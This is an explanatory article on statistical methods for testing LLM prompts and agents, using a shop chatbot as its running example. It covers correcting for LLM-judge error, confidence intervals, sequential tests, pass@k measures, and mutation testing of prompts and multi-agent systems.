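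If the shop knows the judge's error rates, it can calculate the true rate from the apparent one. Subtracting b from the apparent rate and dividing by a minus b gives (0.875 - 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.90, the true rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the failure limit instead. If the shop can tolerate 10% bad replies, it should accept up to 12.5% reported failures from this judge.

To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of replies that the judge has also marked. Suppose they label 100 good replies and 100 bad ones. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected pass rate of 90% would still be uncertain by about 5 points in either direction, however many other replies the judge marked. Most of that uncertainty comes from the good replies, because the test contains many more of them. Labelling about five good replies for every bad one would reduce it to about 4 points with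 the same total of 200 labels.

The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the labelled sample and on the test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that a judge's accuracy can be uneven across a test set. Suppose the updated chatbot phrases its refund promises more subtly, and the judge now accepts 40% of bad replies. It would report 84% when the true rate was 80%, and a 10-point fall would look like a 3.5-point fall. The shop would need new human labels to detect the change in the judge's error rate.

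Improving the judge helps, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites several studies in which judges stayed inaccurate after researchers had optimised the judges' prompts or trained them to match human labels. Even small error rates can matter when a test requires a high pass rate. Yang and colleagues counted an unstated requirement as met only if at least 98% of outputs passed. If the judge wrongly rejected 3% of good outputs, a requirement that every output met would score only 97%, so the true share of requirements that models met by default may be higher than 41.1%.

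The labels are also a problem, because Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on which outputs are correct or have a rule for settling disagreements. The shop's staff would have to decide what counts as promising a refund before they could say how often the judge is wrong.

### Finding gaps in a marking scheme

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for marking an answer. It gives the judge something more definite than "Is this reply good?", but it can leave out requirements just as a prompt can. *Mubric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts mutation testing to find these gaps. It plants a defect in a good response and checks whether the score falls. If the score barely moves, the rubric probably lacks a criterion for that defect.

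The researchers had a language model compare 1,000 pairs of responses, one marked as better in each, and describe what was wrong with the worse one. From these descriptions they built 201 reusable recipes for damaging a response, such as inventing a fact or breaking a step in the reasoning. For a new task, Mubric writes a first rubric and a reference answer, applies the relevant recipes, and has another model confirm that each change made the answer worse. It then revises the rubric to penalise any defects the first version missed, and keeps the revision only if it works better on the same damaged answers.

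One task asked for a tahini recipe. Mubric damaged the recipe by inserting the false claim that toasting sesame seeds removes all their natural oils. The first rubric checked the ingredients and the order of the steps, and gave both the original and the damaged recipe 100 out of 100. The revised rubric included a criterion for factual accuracy, and the damaged recipe's score dropped to 87.5.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on 703 tasks, each with a pair of responses, one of them known to be better. A rubric was right if it gave the better response the higher score. Mubric's rubrics were right 57.3% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the best of six other methods. Both figures are low for a choice between two answers, but the benchmarks include pairs with subtle differences and misleading presentation, and the two judges were small models. With the better judge, GPT-5.4-mini,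 Mubric's rubrics were right between 60% and 66% of the time on each of the five sets of tasks.

A further experiment with the weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, supports planting defects. The first rubrics scored 47.9% and the revised ones 51.8%. Asking a model to improve the rubrics without showing it any missed defects lowered the score to 45.4%. Inventing new kinds of defects for each task, instead of using the 201 recipes, gave 44.2%.

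The recipes come from faults in other responses, so they bring in information from outside the prompt. They could lead to a criterion about accuracy or completeness that the shop had never thought of. They are much less likely to reveal a rule specific to the shop, such as which products it must recall. Similarly, Yang, Zhang and colleagues left safety tasks out of their evaluation because the right answer may depend on a policy that the task doesn't state.

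Someone at the shop therefore has to write such rules down, but they don't all have to go into the prompt. Yang, Shi and colleagues recommend keeping a separate list of requirements and testing all of them whenever the prompt or the model changes. They also used an automatic search to choose which of 20 requirements to state in prompts for Llama 3.3. The selected prompts were over 40% shorter than prompts that stated 19 of the requirements, and their outputs met 3.8% more of the full list on average.

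## How many runs does it take to say that a prompt passes?

Suppose the shop has turned its list of requirements into 100 tests, each a customer message with a check on the reply. The chatbot passes each test 95% of the time, which the shop considers good enough. If the shop runs every test once, the chance that all 100 pass is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Nearly every run of the suite will produce failures, about five on average, and different tests will fail each time even though nobody has changed the prompt.

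These tests are flaky because the chatbot's replies vary, so repairing the tests won't help. The shop can instead require a minimum pass rate on each message, such as 85%. It then has to decide how many runs of each message are enough to check this.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Suppose the chatbot replies acceptably to the broken-parcel message in 18 of 20 runs. That is 90%, but a chatbot with a true pass rate of 80% would do at least this well about one time in five. A confidence interval shows the range of true pass rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, works well for small numbers of runs:

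```
(p + z²/2n ± z × sqrt(p(1 - p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. For 18 passes in 20, the interval runs from 70% to 97%. It includes the shop's threshold of 85%, so the shop can't yet tell whether the chatbot meets that threshold.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) is a framework for testing agents, which are language models that can use tools and work through several steps. It defines three verdicts: pass if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise. After an inconclusive verdict, the tester needs more runs or has to decide without them.

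| Acceptable replies | 95% Wilson interval | Verdict at a threshold of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 20 | 43% to 82% | Fail |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

With 20 runs, a prompt can never pass at the 85% threshold, because even 20 acceptable replies give an interval that starts at 84%. If the chatbot keeps passing 90% of the time, the shop needs about 200 runs to confirm that its pass rate is above the threshold.

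Many evaluators use a simpler interval, p ± 1.96 × sqrt(p(1 - p)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem and needs a large sample. For 18 passes in 20, it runs from 77% to an impossible 103%, and for 20 in 20 it has no width. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations with known success rates and 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which combines the results with a starting assumption about the rate.

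*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an earlier guide from Anthropic, recommends the simple interval. The two guides mostly address different tests. Miller's examples include benchmarks with thousands of questions, where the choice of interval hardly matters, but the shop's test is closer to the cases that worry Bowyer and colleagues.

All these intervals assume independent runs. Bhardwaj notes that some providers store replies and return the same one to identical messages, so 20 runs might contain only one new reply. If an LLM judge marks the replies, the interval describes the apparent pass rate, which the shop still has to correct for the judge's mistakes.

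### Detecting a fall from 90% to 80%

Comparing two versions of a prompt takes more runs than checking one against a threshold, because both pass rates are uncertain. The shop has to choose how often it will accept a false alarm and how often it wants to catch a real decline. The second figure is the test's power. A standard formula then gives the number of runs:

```
runs per version = (z1 + z2)² × (p1(1 - p1) + p2(1 - p2)) / (p1 - p2)²
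```

z1 is 1.96 for a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction, and z2 is 1.28 for 90% power. To detect a fall in the pass rate on a single message from 90% to 80%, the formula gives (1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or 263 runs of each version. Detecting a fall to 70% would take 79 runs per version, while detecting a fall to 85% would take 915.

Bhardwaj gives a much lower estimate of about 100 runs for a ten-point drop with the same error rates, and 109 in a worked example. The formulas in *AgentAssay* don't support either number. One gives 190 runs for a starting pass rate of 90%, and the other, which tests only for declines, gives 215 per version. The shop would need only about 102 runs of the new version if it knew that the old pass rate was exactly 90% and tested only for a fall. If it has to estimate both rates from 100 runs each, the two-sided test has only a 52% chance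 of detecting the fall.

Another problem with Bhardwaj's rule is that it declares a regression only when the observed fall is both statistically significant and at least as large as the smallest fall the tester cares about. Suppose the shop sets that minimum at ten points and the true fall is exactly ten. By chance, the observed fall will be less than ten points about half the time, so the rule will miss about half of these regressions however many runs the shop does. To catch ten-point falls reliably, the shop would have to set a lower minimum.

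### Stopping when the evidence is clear

If the first ten replies all promise a refund, the shop doesn't need another 253 to know that something is wrong. But if it recalculated an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stopped at the first clear result, its error rate would rise above 5%, because each check is another opportunity to reach a wrong conclusion by chance.

The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two possible pass rates, such as 90% and 80%, and keeps a running total of the evidence. After each run, the tester adds the logarithm of the outcome's probability at 80% divided by its probability at 90%. An acceptable reply adds log(0.8/0.9), or -0.118. A bad one adds log(0.2/0.1), or 0.693, so it cancels out about six good ones. The test stops when the total reaches one of two boundaries:

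```
pass if total ≤ log(β / (1 - α)) = log(0.10 / 0.95) = -2.25
fail if total ≥ log((1 - β) / α) = log(0.90 / 0.05) =  2.89
```

α is the accepted chance of failing a prompt whose true rate of good replies is 90%, and β is the accepted chance of passing one whose true rate is 80%. Twenty good replies in a row are enough to pass a prompt, and five bad ones in a row are enough to fail it.

By Wald's formulas, the test takes about 54 runs on average if the true rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half the 102 that a fixed-length test would need. (Bhardwaj gives an average of 34 runs for the 80% case, but the formula in *AgentAssay* gives 54.) If the true rate is 85%, halfway between the two, the average rises to about 78, and some tests take many more runs.

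A practical test therefore needs a maximum number of runs, after which the result is inconclusive. Bhardwaj suggests stopping at 30 runs in routine checks for drops of 15 points or more in the pass rate. But comparing a 90% pass rate with a 75% one takes 26 to 28 runs on average, so many of those checks would reach the limit without a verdict.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a different stopping rule that ends the test once the estimate is precise enough. This rule suits a shop that wants to know how good its chatbot is, while Wald's test is better for deciding whether to release a new version. If the test covers several messages, the shop should put them in random order, because easy ones grouped at the start could distort the result.

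### Repeating a message or adding new ones

The calculations so far concern one message. The shop also wants to know how often the chatbot replies acceptably to customers in general, so it needs to test many different messages.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show why repeated runs are a poor substitute for more tasks. They simulated 20 tasks, gave each a random success rate between 0% and 100%, and ran each one 20 times. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's chance error) of 2.5 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 43% to 53%. The correct standard error is 7.3 points, which gives an interval of about 34% to 63%. It is larger because a different set of 20 tasks might have been easier or harder.

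The variance, which is the square of the standard error, has two parts:

```
variance of the average =
  (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / runs per task) / number of tasks
```

Extra runs reduce only the second part, while extra tasks reduce both. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. With a budget of 400 runs, the shop would learn most about its overall pass rate by running 400 different messages once each.

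Testers still need repeats to find out which messages cause trouble. Milletarì and Kundu also point out that repeats can give a precise average for a fixed set of tasks, if the tester makes no claim about other tasks. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmark reports often confuse different notions of performance. They propose statistical models that separate the sources of variation and estimate how difficult each item is.

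Adding messages helps less if they resemble one another. If the shop writes ten versions of the broken-parcel complaint, the chatbot will probably handle them in similar ways, so they provide less information than ten unrelated messages. Miller found that accounting for such grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 groups of text. This correction also needs a fairly large sample, though. In simulations with few questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that it still gave intervals that were too narrow, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups was reliable.

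Setting the temperature to zero means each message needs only one run, but Miller advises against it unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. For example, a model's success rates on a set of true-or-false questions might be spread evenly from 0% to 100% at the normal temperature. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question with a 60% success rate right and always gets one with a 40% success rate wrong, so the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Temperature zero therefore removes variation that repeated runs could have averaged out and adds variation that only new questions can reduce.

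The shop can compare two prompts with fewer runs by giving both the same messages and calculating the difference in score on each one. Hard messages tend to lower both scores, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. In one of Miller's examples, pairing reduces the variance by a third. Even so, detecting a three-point difference with 80% power takes about 970 independent questions.

### False alarms in a large suite

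Suppose the shop replaces single runs with statistical tests that compare the old and new prompts on each of 50 messages, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per message. If the new prompt is just as good and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is still 1 - 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

AgentAssay uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction to prevent this. For each message, the tester calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. The message with the smallest of the 50 p-values counts as a regression if that value is at most 0.05/50, or 0.001. The next smallest must be at most 0.05/49, and so on until one exceeds its limit. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across the suite to at most 5%. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that applies corrections for multiple comparisons and calculates clustered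 standard errors.

A stricter significance level makes real declines harder to detect. At a level of 0.001, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% with 90% power takes 523 runs per version, about twice as many as before. Testing 50 messages would then take more than 26,000 runs of the new prompt.

The correction also does not resolve inconclusive results. Under Bhardwaj's scheme, the suite fails if any test fails and passes only if all of them pass. If none fails but at least one is inconclusive, a person has to review the release. With 50 messages and a limited budget, every release could easily need review. The shop could reserve individual tests for the few messages where a bad reply would be expensive, and judge the rest by their average.

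### One success in several tries, or success every time

Some benchmarks count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in k attempts (pass@k), while others require all k attempts to succeed (pass^k). If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the task is 1 - (1 - p)^k under pass@k and p^k under pass^k. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. It has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 34% chance of succeeding in all three.

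The first measure makes sense when something can pick out the good attempt, such as a set of tests that checks a computer program. But the shop sends every reply to a customer, so a good reply on the second attempt doesn't undo a false promise on the first. The two measures can differ widely. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work, reports that on one group of 48 tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash was right at least once in three attempts on 54% of tasks, but all three times on only 31%.

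*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives formulas for estimating both measures from n runs of a task with c successes, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n:

```
at least one of k succeeds = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)
all k succeed              = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

For the shop's 18 passes in 20 and k = 5, the estimates are 100% and 55%. The first is 100% because only two runs failed, so any five of the 20 include at least one pass. A simpler estimate of the second measure, (18/20)⁵, gives 59%, but Milletarì and Kundu explain that it is too high on average.

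They also warn against applying these formulas to an average pass rate. Suppose the chatbot always answers one message correctly and answers another correctly half the time, so its average pass rate is 75%. The chance of three correct replies in a row is 100% for the first message and 12.5% for the second, which averages to 56%. Cubing the average pass rate would instead give 42%.

Whether an improvement is visible can depend on the measure. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks. The average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points in each of five areas. When success meant solving a task at least once in five attempts, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 attempts the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already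 sometimes solve.

NAAIMES is an international network whose members include the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells evaluators to choose the measure that fits their purpose and to state which one they used. It also recommends running each item several times and reporting the uncertainty. For ranking models, *Don’t Pass@𝑘* recommends replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate, which gave stable rankings from fewer samples on several mathematics competitions.

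### What AgentAssay's experiments measured

Bhardwaj tested AgentAssay in 7,605 runs with five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral-Large-3, Llama-4-Maverick and Phi-4. The tasks covered online shopping, customer support and writing code. One experiment compared ways of checking for a regression on ten combinations of model and task area, with 25 repetitions of each.

| Method | Average new runs per check | Reported detection power |
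|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | 0% |
| Wald's test | 22 | 0% |
| Wald's test with fingerprints | 20.3 | 86% |
| Full system, using stored records | 0 | 94% |

The apparent 78% saving in runs from Wald's test comes from only the easiest case, because every model passed every run. Every test took 22 runs, the number Wald's formula gives for an unbroken series of passes when the test compares 100% with 90%. For a chatbot whose true pass rate is 90%, the earlier comparison of 90% with 80% would take about 54 runs on average, a saving of less than half compared with 100 runs.

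The detection power figures of 86% and 94% measure how often the system detected a difference in behaviour. (Elsewhere, *AgentAssay* gives these figures as 79% and 98%.) Power normally means the chance of detecting a real decline, but the pass rate hadn't declined, which is why the first two methods scored 0%. Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation, so these results can't show how often the system would detect a real fall in quality or raise a false alarm.

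The system reduces each run to a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, which describe features such as the tools the agent used, the number of steps, the length of the output and the cost. A statistical test called Hotelling's T² then compares the average fingerprints of two versions. A fingerprint contains more information than a pass or fail, so the method could warn the shop early that something has changed.

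But a change in behaviour may be harmless. If the chatbot's replies grow from 40 words to 60, the fingerprint changes even though every reply is still within the 80-word limit. More worryingly, a false promise of a refund could leave the fingerprint nearly unchanged, because it can be as long as a correct refusal and involve the same tools and steps.

The full system needed no new runs because it analysed stored records of earlier ones. Such records can be enough to check whether past replies broke a rule, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that testing a new version for regressions requires new runs of that version. If the shop has just edited its prompt, it can halve the number of new runs by using its records of the old version as the baseline.

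The cost of those runs varies widely. Bhardwaj motivates the system with complex agents that cost $5 to $15 per run, so 100 runs of each of 50 tests would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In the experiment, 100 runs cost an average of 29 cents. At that price, the 263 runs needed to detect a ten-point fall would cost the shop less than a dollar per message, so it could afford a much more sensitive test than the one Bhardwaj was trying to make cheaper.

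## Can mutation testing show whether a prompt's tests are any good?

If all of the shop's tests pass, the prompt may be good, or the tests may be too weak to detect a bad one. The shop can check its tests by damaging the prompt on purpose. If it deletes "Never promise a refund" and every test still passes, it may have no test that would catch a refund promise.

Researchers also use "mutation" to mean altering users' messages to test a model. LEST, the tool in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), uses seven operators to make variants of 97 requests, then evaluates models on those variants. A bad reply to an altered message counts against the chatbot. To evaluate the tests instead, a tester damages the developer's prompt and reruns the suite; if it still passes, that counts against the tests.

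Two tools have names that differ only in capitalization. *MutEval* rewrites programming tasks to measure how robust code-writing models are. *muteval*, an open-source tool last updated in October 2026, damages a developer's prompt to find gaps in its tests.

### Damaging the six instructions

A mutation operator is a rule for making mutants. Bhardwaj's AgentAssay has four for prompts: replace a word with a synonym, reorder the instructions, insert irrelevant text, or delete an instruction. muteval can also negate or weaken an instruction. *llm-mutation*, a smaller tool with six operators, can widen or narrow the topics that a prompt allows. Similar changes to the shop's prompt might look like this:

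| Operator | Mutant | Customer message that should expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Instruction 4 is gone | "Where is my parcel?" |
| Negate | "Always promise a refund" | "My parcel arrived broken" |
| Weaken | "Keep each answer under 300 words" | A complaint that raises five questions |
| Widen | "Answer questions on any topic" | "Can you help with my maths homework?" |
| Reorder | Instruction 5 moves to the end | None in particular |
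| Add noise | A paragraph on the shop's history | None in particular |

The last two mutants leave every instruction intact, so a good chatbot should behave as before. If moving instruction 5 leads to refund promises, the tests should detect the change, but if it has no effect, there is nothing to detect. Bhardwaj expects a well-designed agent to behave the same after synonym changes and reordering but differently after a deletion, yet his mutation score gives the same weight to every mutant that changes behaviour. muteval reports the results for reordered and paraphrased prompts but leaves them out of its score.

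### When does a suite kill a mutant?

With ordinary code, one different test result is enough to kill a mutant. The first tools for neural networks used a similar rule. One early definition, described in *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* (2025), counted a mutant as killed if it got at least one input wrong that the original network got right. *DeepMutation* (2018) points out that a large test set kills mutants too easily, so its score counts how many classes of input contain a test that exposes the mutant.

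Randomness in training causes a further problem. Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, note that the same change can look harmful with one random seed and negligible with another. DeepCrime, a mutation tool from 2021, therefore trains the original and the mutant several times and compares the two sets of accuracy scores:

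```
killed if p-value < α and effect size ≥ β
```

The effect-size condition excludes differences too small to matter. *TopoMap* (2025) uses this kind of rule with 20 trainings of each network.

Even this rule raises some false alarms. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated DeepCrime's test with different trained copies and also ran it on unmutated networks, which the test classed as mutants in 6% of cases. The researchers concluded that testers should ask how likely a kill is, instead of whether it happened. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) measures this likelihood as the share of repeated trainings in which a given test input exposes the mutant.

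A prompt doesn't need retraining, so repeated runs are much cheaper. Bhardwaj adapts the statistical rule by running the original and the mutant many times on each test. The suite kills the mutant if at least one of these things happens on at least one test:

- The verdict (pass, fail or inconclusive) changes.
- The pass rates differ by at least a chosen minimum, and the difference is statistically significant.
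- The outputs, or features such as the tools the agent used, have a significantly different distribution.

Bhardwaj's experiments included 750 runs labeled mutation analysis. The results cover the length, cost and speed of the runs but include no mutation scores, so they can't show whether this definition works.

### Killing a prompt that has not changed

One way to check a kill rule is to apply it to an exact copy of the prompt. The copy should survive, because there is no change to detect.

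Suppose the shop uses 20 tests, each with a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. If one difference is enough, the suite kills the copy with probability 1 - 0.95^20, or about 64%. *UAMTERS* (2026), which applies mutation testing to the vision software of robots, also counts a significant difference on any one test case as a kill. For the comparison of pass rates, the probability may be lower than 64%, because exact tests on small samples often have an error rate below 5% and Bhardwaj also requires a minimum difference. But his other two conditions add more ways to kill the copy by chance.

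The condition on verdicts is especially unreliable near a threshold. Bhardwaj's definition covers a change from pass to inconclusive, although he describes the condition as a flip between pass and fail. Suppose the chatbot's true pass rate is 90%, the threshold is 85%, and the shop runs each version 200 times. The verdict is a pass if at least 180 replies are acceptable, which happens about 56% of the time. Otherwise it is almost always inconclusive. Two identical prompts would therefore get different verdicts about half the time.

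A simpler method is to run each test three times and take the majority result. If the pass rate is 70%, the majority passes with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78%, and fails the other 22% of the time. The original and its copy then disagree with probability 2 × 0.784 × 0.216, or about 34%. Majority voting works much better at high pass rates, but a large suite brings the problem back:

| Pass rate on each test | Chance that one test kills an identical copy | Chance that at least one of 20 tests does |
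|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.4% | 25% |
| 90% | 5.4% | 67% |
| 80% | 19% | 98% |
| 70% | 34% | Over 99.9% |

muteval uses majority votes too, but it requires the original prompt to pass first. It also discounts a kill if the failing output is one that the original produces as well. That helps when outputs are short labels. The shop's chatbot rarely writes the same reply twice, so the comparison would have to focus on some part of the behaviour, such as whether the reply contains a refund promise.

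The shop could correct for multiple tests, as it would when looking for regressions, but often it can choose the relevant test in advance instead. If it deletes instruction 5, it knows that a message asking for a refund should expose the mutant. Checking only that test at the 5% level keeps the chance of a false kill at 5%, although the shop may miss side effects on other instructions.

A mutation test should also include some unchanged copies of the prompt among the mutants. If the suite kills three of 20 copies, some of its other kills are probably false too.

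Mutation testing needs far more runs to detect subtle damage than obvious damage. If deleting an instruction lowers the pass rate on its test from 90% to 30%, about nine runs of each version give a 90% chance of detecting the fall. Correcting for 20 tests raises that to about 16 runs. If the pass rate falls only to 80%, detecting the change takes 263 runs of each version, even without a correction.

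### Why a mutant survives

Besides a missing test or a harmless change, a surviving prompt mutant can mean that the tester did too few runs.

Suppose the shop deletes instruction 6, which tells the chatbot to offer a human colleague when it can't solve a problem. If every test message describes a problem the chatbot can solve, the mutant survives because of a gap in the tests. Deleting instruction 2 might have no effect, because the model is polite by default. Deleting instruction 4 might lower the share of replies that ask for an order number from 90% to 80%, a fall the shop could easily miss with 100 runs of each version.

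To tell these cases apart, the shop can write a message aimed at the deleted instruction and run it many times on both versions. If the replies differ between versions, the suite either lacked such a message or had too few runs. If they don't, the instruction may be redundant, but only for the current model. Yang and colleagues found that model updates can remove default behaviour, so the shop should keep its politeness test even if instruction 2 does nothing today.

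Equivalent mutants, which the mutation score leaves out, are harder to identify for a prompt than for code. Bhardwaj defines a mutant as equivalent if its outputs have the same distribution as the original's for every possible input. No finite test can establish that, so he suggests presuming a mutant equivalent if a set number of runs on a set number of scenarios shows no significant difference.

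This shortcut can make the score meaningless. If the shop used the same 20 tests and the same significance level to look for equivalent mutants, it would presume every surviving mutant equivalent and exclude it, so the score would be 100% however weak the tests were.

DeepCrime avoids this by using different data to decide which mutants to exclude. According to *muPRL* (2024), DeepCrime treats a mutant as likely equivalent if even the training data can't distinguish it from the original. muPRL also leaves out trivial mutants, which would raise the score without showing which tests are better. A prompt has no training data, but the shop could use a large sample of past customer messages instead.

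muteval's demonstration shows how much the treatment of survivors matters. The tests killed seven of 21 mutants, for a score of 33%, with a confidence interval from 17% to 55%. For 11 of the others, the output on the test cases didn't change at all. Leaving those out gives an "effective score" of seven out of ten, or 70%, with an interval from 40% to 89%.

The higher score can hide gaps in the tests, since an output may stay the same only because no test needed the missing instruction. If the shop deleted instruction 6 and had no test with an unsolvable problem, muteval could count that mutant as unchanged. The effective score measures how well the checks detect changes in the replies, while the lower score also falls when the tests lack a needed customer message or a mutant is harmless.

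### Mutating worked examples

Some prompts teach a task mainly through examples, such as 20 film reviews labelled positive or negative. *MILE* (Wei, Zhang and Sun, 2024) applied mutation testing to such prompts. Its six operators give an example the wrong label, give it a meaningless label, cut its text in half, shuffle the examples, insert an example from a translation task, or repeat an example. Each operator produced 20 mutants per prompt, for a total of 120.

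The researchers tested three models with about 7 billion parameters on five classification tasks. They compared balanced test sets with skewed sets of the same size. In the skewed sets, half the cases came from one class and the rest came equally from all classes. On average, the balanced sets killed 67.6% of mutants and the skewed sets killed 44.2%.

This is encouraging, because testers generally want cases from every class. But Wei and colleagues used balance to define a good test set and didn't check whether the higher-scoring sets found more real faults. A mutant counted as killed if it misclassified just one case that the original got right, so the score rose as test sets grew. The skewed sets may have scored lower mainly because they had fewer cases from some classes, and so fewer chances to expose a mutant.

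The results for individual operators show that a kill may depend more on the model than on the tests. On 59% of the test cases that the original prompt got right, at least one of the 20 shuffled prompts gave a wrong answer. The figure was 52% for wrong labels and only 13% for shortened examples. Shuffling was the easiest change to detect, even though it removes no information. A suite can therefore get a high score because the prompt is fragile, even if the tests are ordinary.

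### Mutating a team of agents

*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on systems in which several agents share the work. In its main example, an airline's triage agent passes each customer either to an agent that answers questions or to one that books seats. Only the booking agent is supposed to change a seat.

Their 14 operators cover four kinds of fault:

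- **Handoffs:** remove, redirect, reverse or add a route from one agent to another.
- **Tools:** remove an agent's access to a tool, redirect it to another tool, rename the tool, or make it return errors.
- **Restrictions:** remove a ban on using a tool, replace the ban with permission, or ban a tool that the agent needs.
- **Agents and instructions:** remove an agent, swap two agents' instructions, or clear an agent's instructions.

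The operators produced 1,873 mutants of ten systems. Kahani and Bagherzadeh limited the number per operator and tested the remaining 1,084 in 29,601 agent runs on GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model.

The study used three definitions of a kill. Under the structural definition, a mutant counts as killed if it changes which tools the agents use, which handoffs they make or which banned calls they attempt. Under the outcome definition, it must change the order of the steps, or whether the agent completes the task or refuses. Under the safety definition, it must make a successful tool call that the original system forbids.

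The full test suite had 403 tests, one for each agent, permitted tool, handoff and restriction. The other three suites were subsets of it. One covered agents within two handoffs of the start, to imitate a developer's quick checks. Another was a random 10% of the tests, and the third had one or two tests per agent, to imitate a task benchmark.

| Suite | Structural kills | Outcome kills | Safety kills | Removed restrictions caught (outcome) |
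|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-style | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% | 28% |
| Random | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% | 19% |
| Task-style | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% | 20% |
| Full | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full suite always scores 100%, because a mutant counts only if the relevant tests in that suite can kill it. The other scores show how much a tester loses by running only some of those tests. None of the smaller suites came from real developers, so their scores are weak evidence of how well companies test their agents.

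The figures of 19% to 28% for removed restrictions are hard to interpret, though they look alarming. Kahani and Bagherzadeh attribute them to agents rarely trying a forbidden action even when nothing prevents it. But elsewhere they write that removing a ban without granting permission leaves the tool impossible to call, and none of the 126 mutants of this kind led to a forbidden call. If the tool was unavailable, a test suite that missed such a mutant didn't miss a security breach.

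The safety column is better evidence. It covers 177 mutants for which at least one test led to a forbidden call, and the smaller suites caught only 40% to 56% of them. Most tests in those suites asked agents to do permitted things, so they caught a lifted ban only when an agent happened to use the forbidden tool. Similarly, if someone deleted the shop's instruction 5, tests with ordinary delivery questions would be unlikely to reveal it, but a test in which a customer demands a refund probably would.

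Only 94 of the 1,084 mutants changed instruction text alone, so the overall scores mostly reflect changes to the code around the prompts. Of the 47 mutants that deleted an agent's instructions, 37 were killable by outcome, and the smaller suites caught 27% to 38% of those. The other ten survived all the relevant tests in the full suite. Those agents' instructions may have had no effect, or the tests may not have covered the situations where the instructions mattered.

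Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times on the original and three times on the mutant, and counted a kill if at least two of the mutant's runs differed from the original's majority result. They included no unchanged copies of the original among the mutants. They say they report how many kills are flaky, but they give no figure. On average, they ran about nine tests on each mutant. If an agent took its usual route in 90% of runs and one alternative route in the rest, nine tests would kill an unchanged copy about 40% of the time.

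That is an illustration, and the actual rate could be much lower. But a false kill by the full suite would also add a mutant with no real effect to the list of killable mutants, and the study would then count that mutant against any smaller suite that missed it. A smaller pilot ranked the suites in the same order, with the full suite first and the random one last. That doesn't settle the question, because a suite with more tests would also produce more kills by chance.

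### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Mutation testing depends on the coupling effect, the assumption that tests which catch small planted faults will also catch larger real ones. Kahani and Bagherzadeh cite studies of ordinary code in which the mutation score was a useful guide to how well tests detected real faults. Bhardwaj uses the same assumption to derive a minimum chance of catching a real regression:

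```
chance of detection ≥ τ × (1 - exp(-δ / δ0))
```

Here τ is the mutation score, δ is the size of the regression's effect on behaviour, and δ0 is a scale that depends on the average effect of one mutation. With a mutation score of 80% and a regression where δ equals δ0, the guaranteed chance is 0.80 × 0.63, or about 51%. But the guarantee holds only if the coupling effect holds, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that nobody has tested this at scale for agents.

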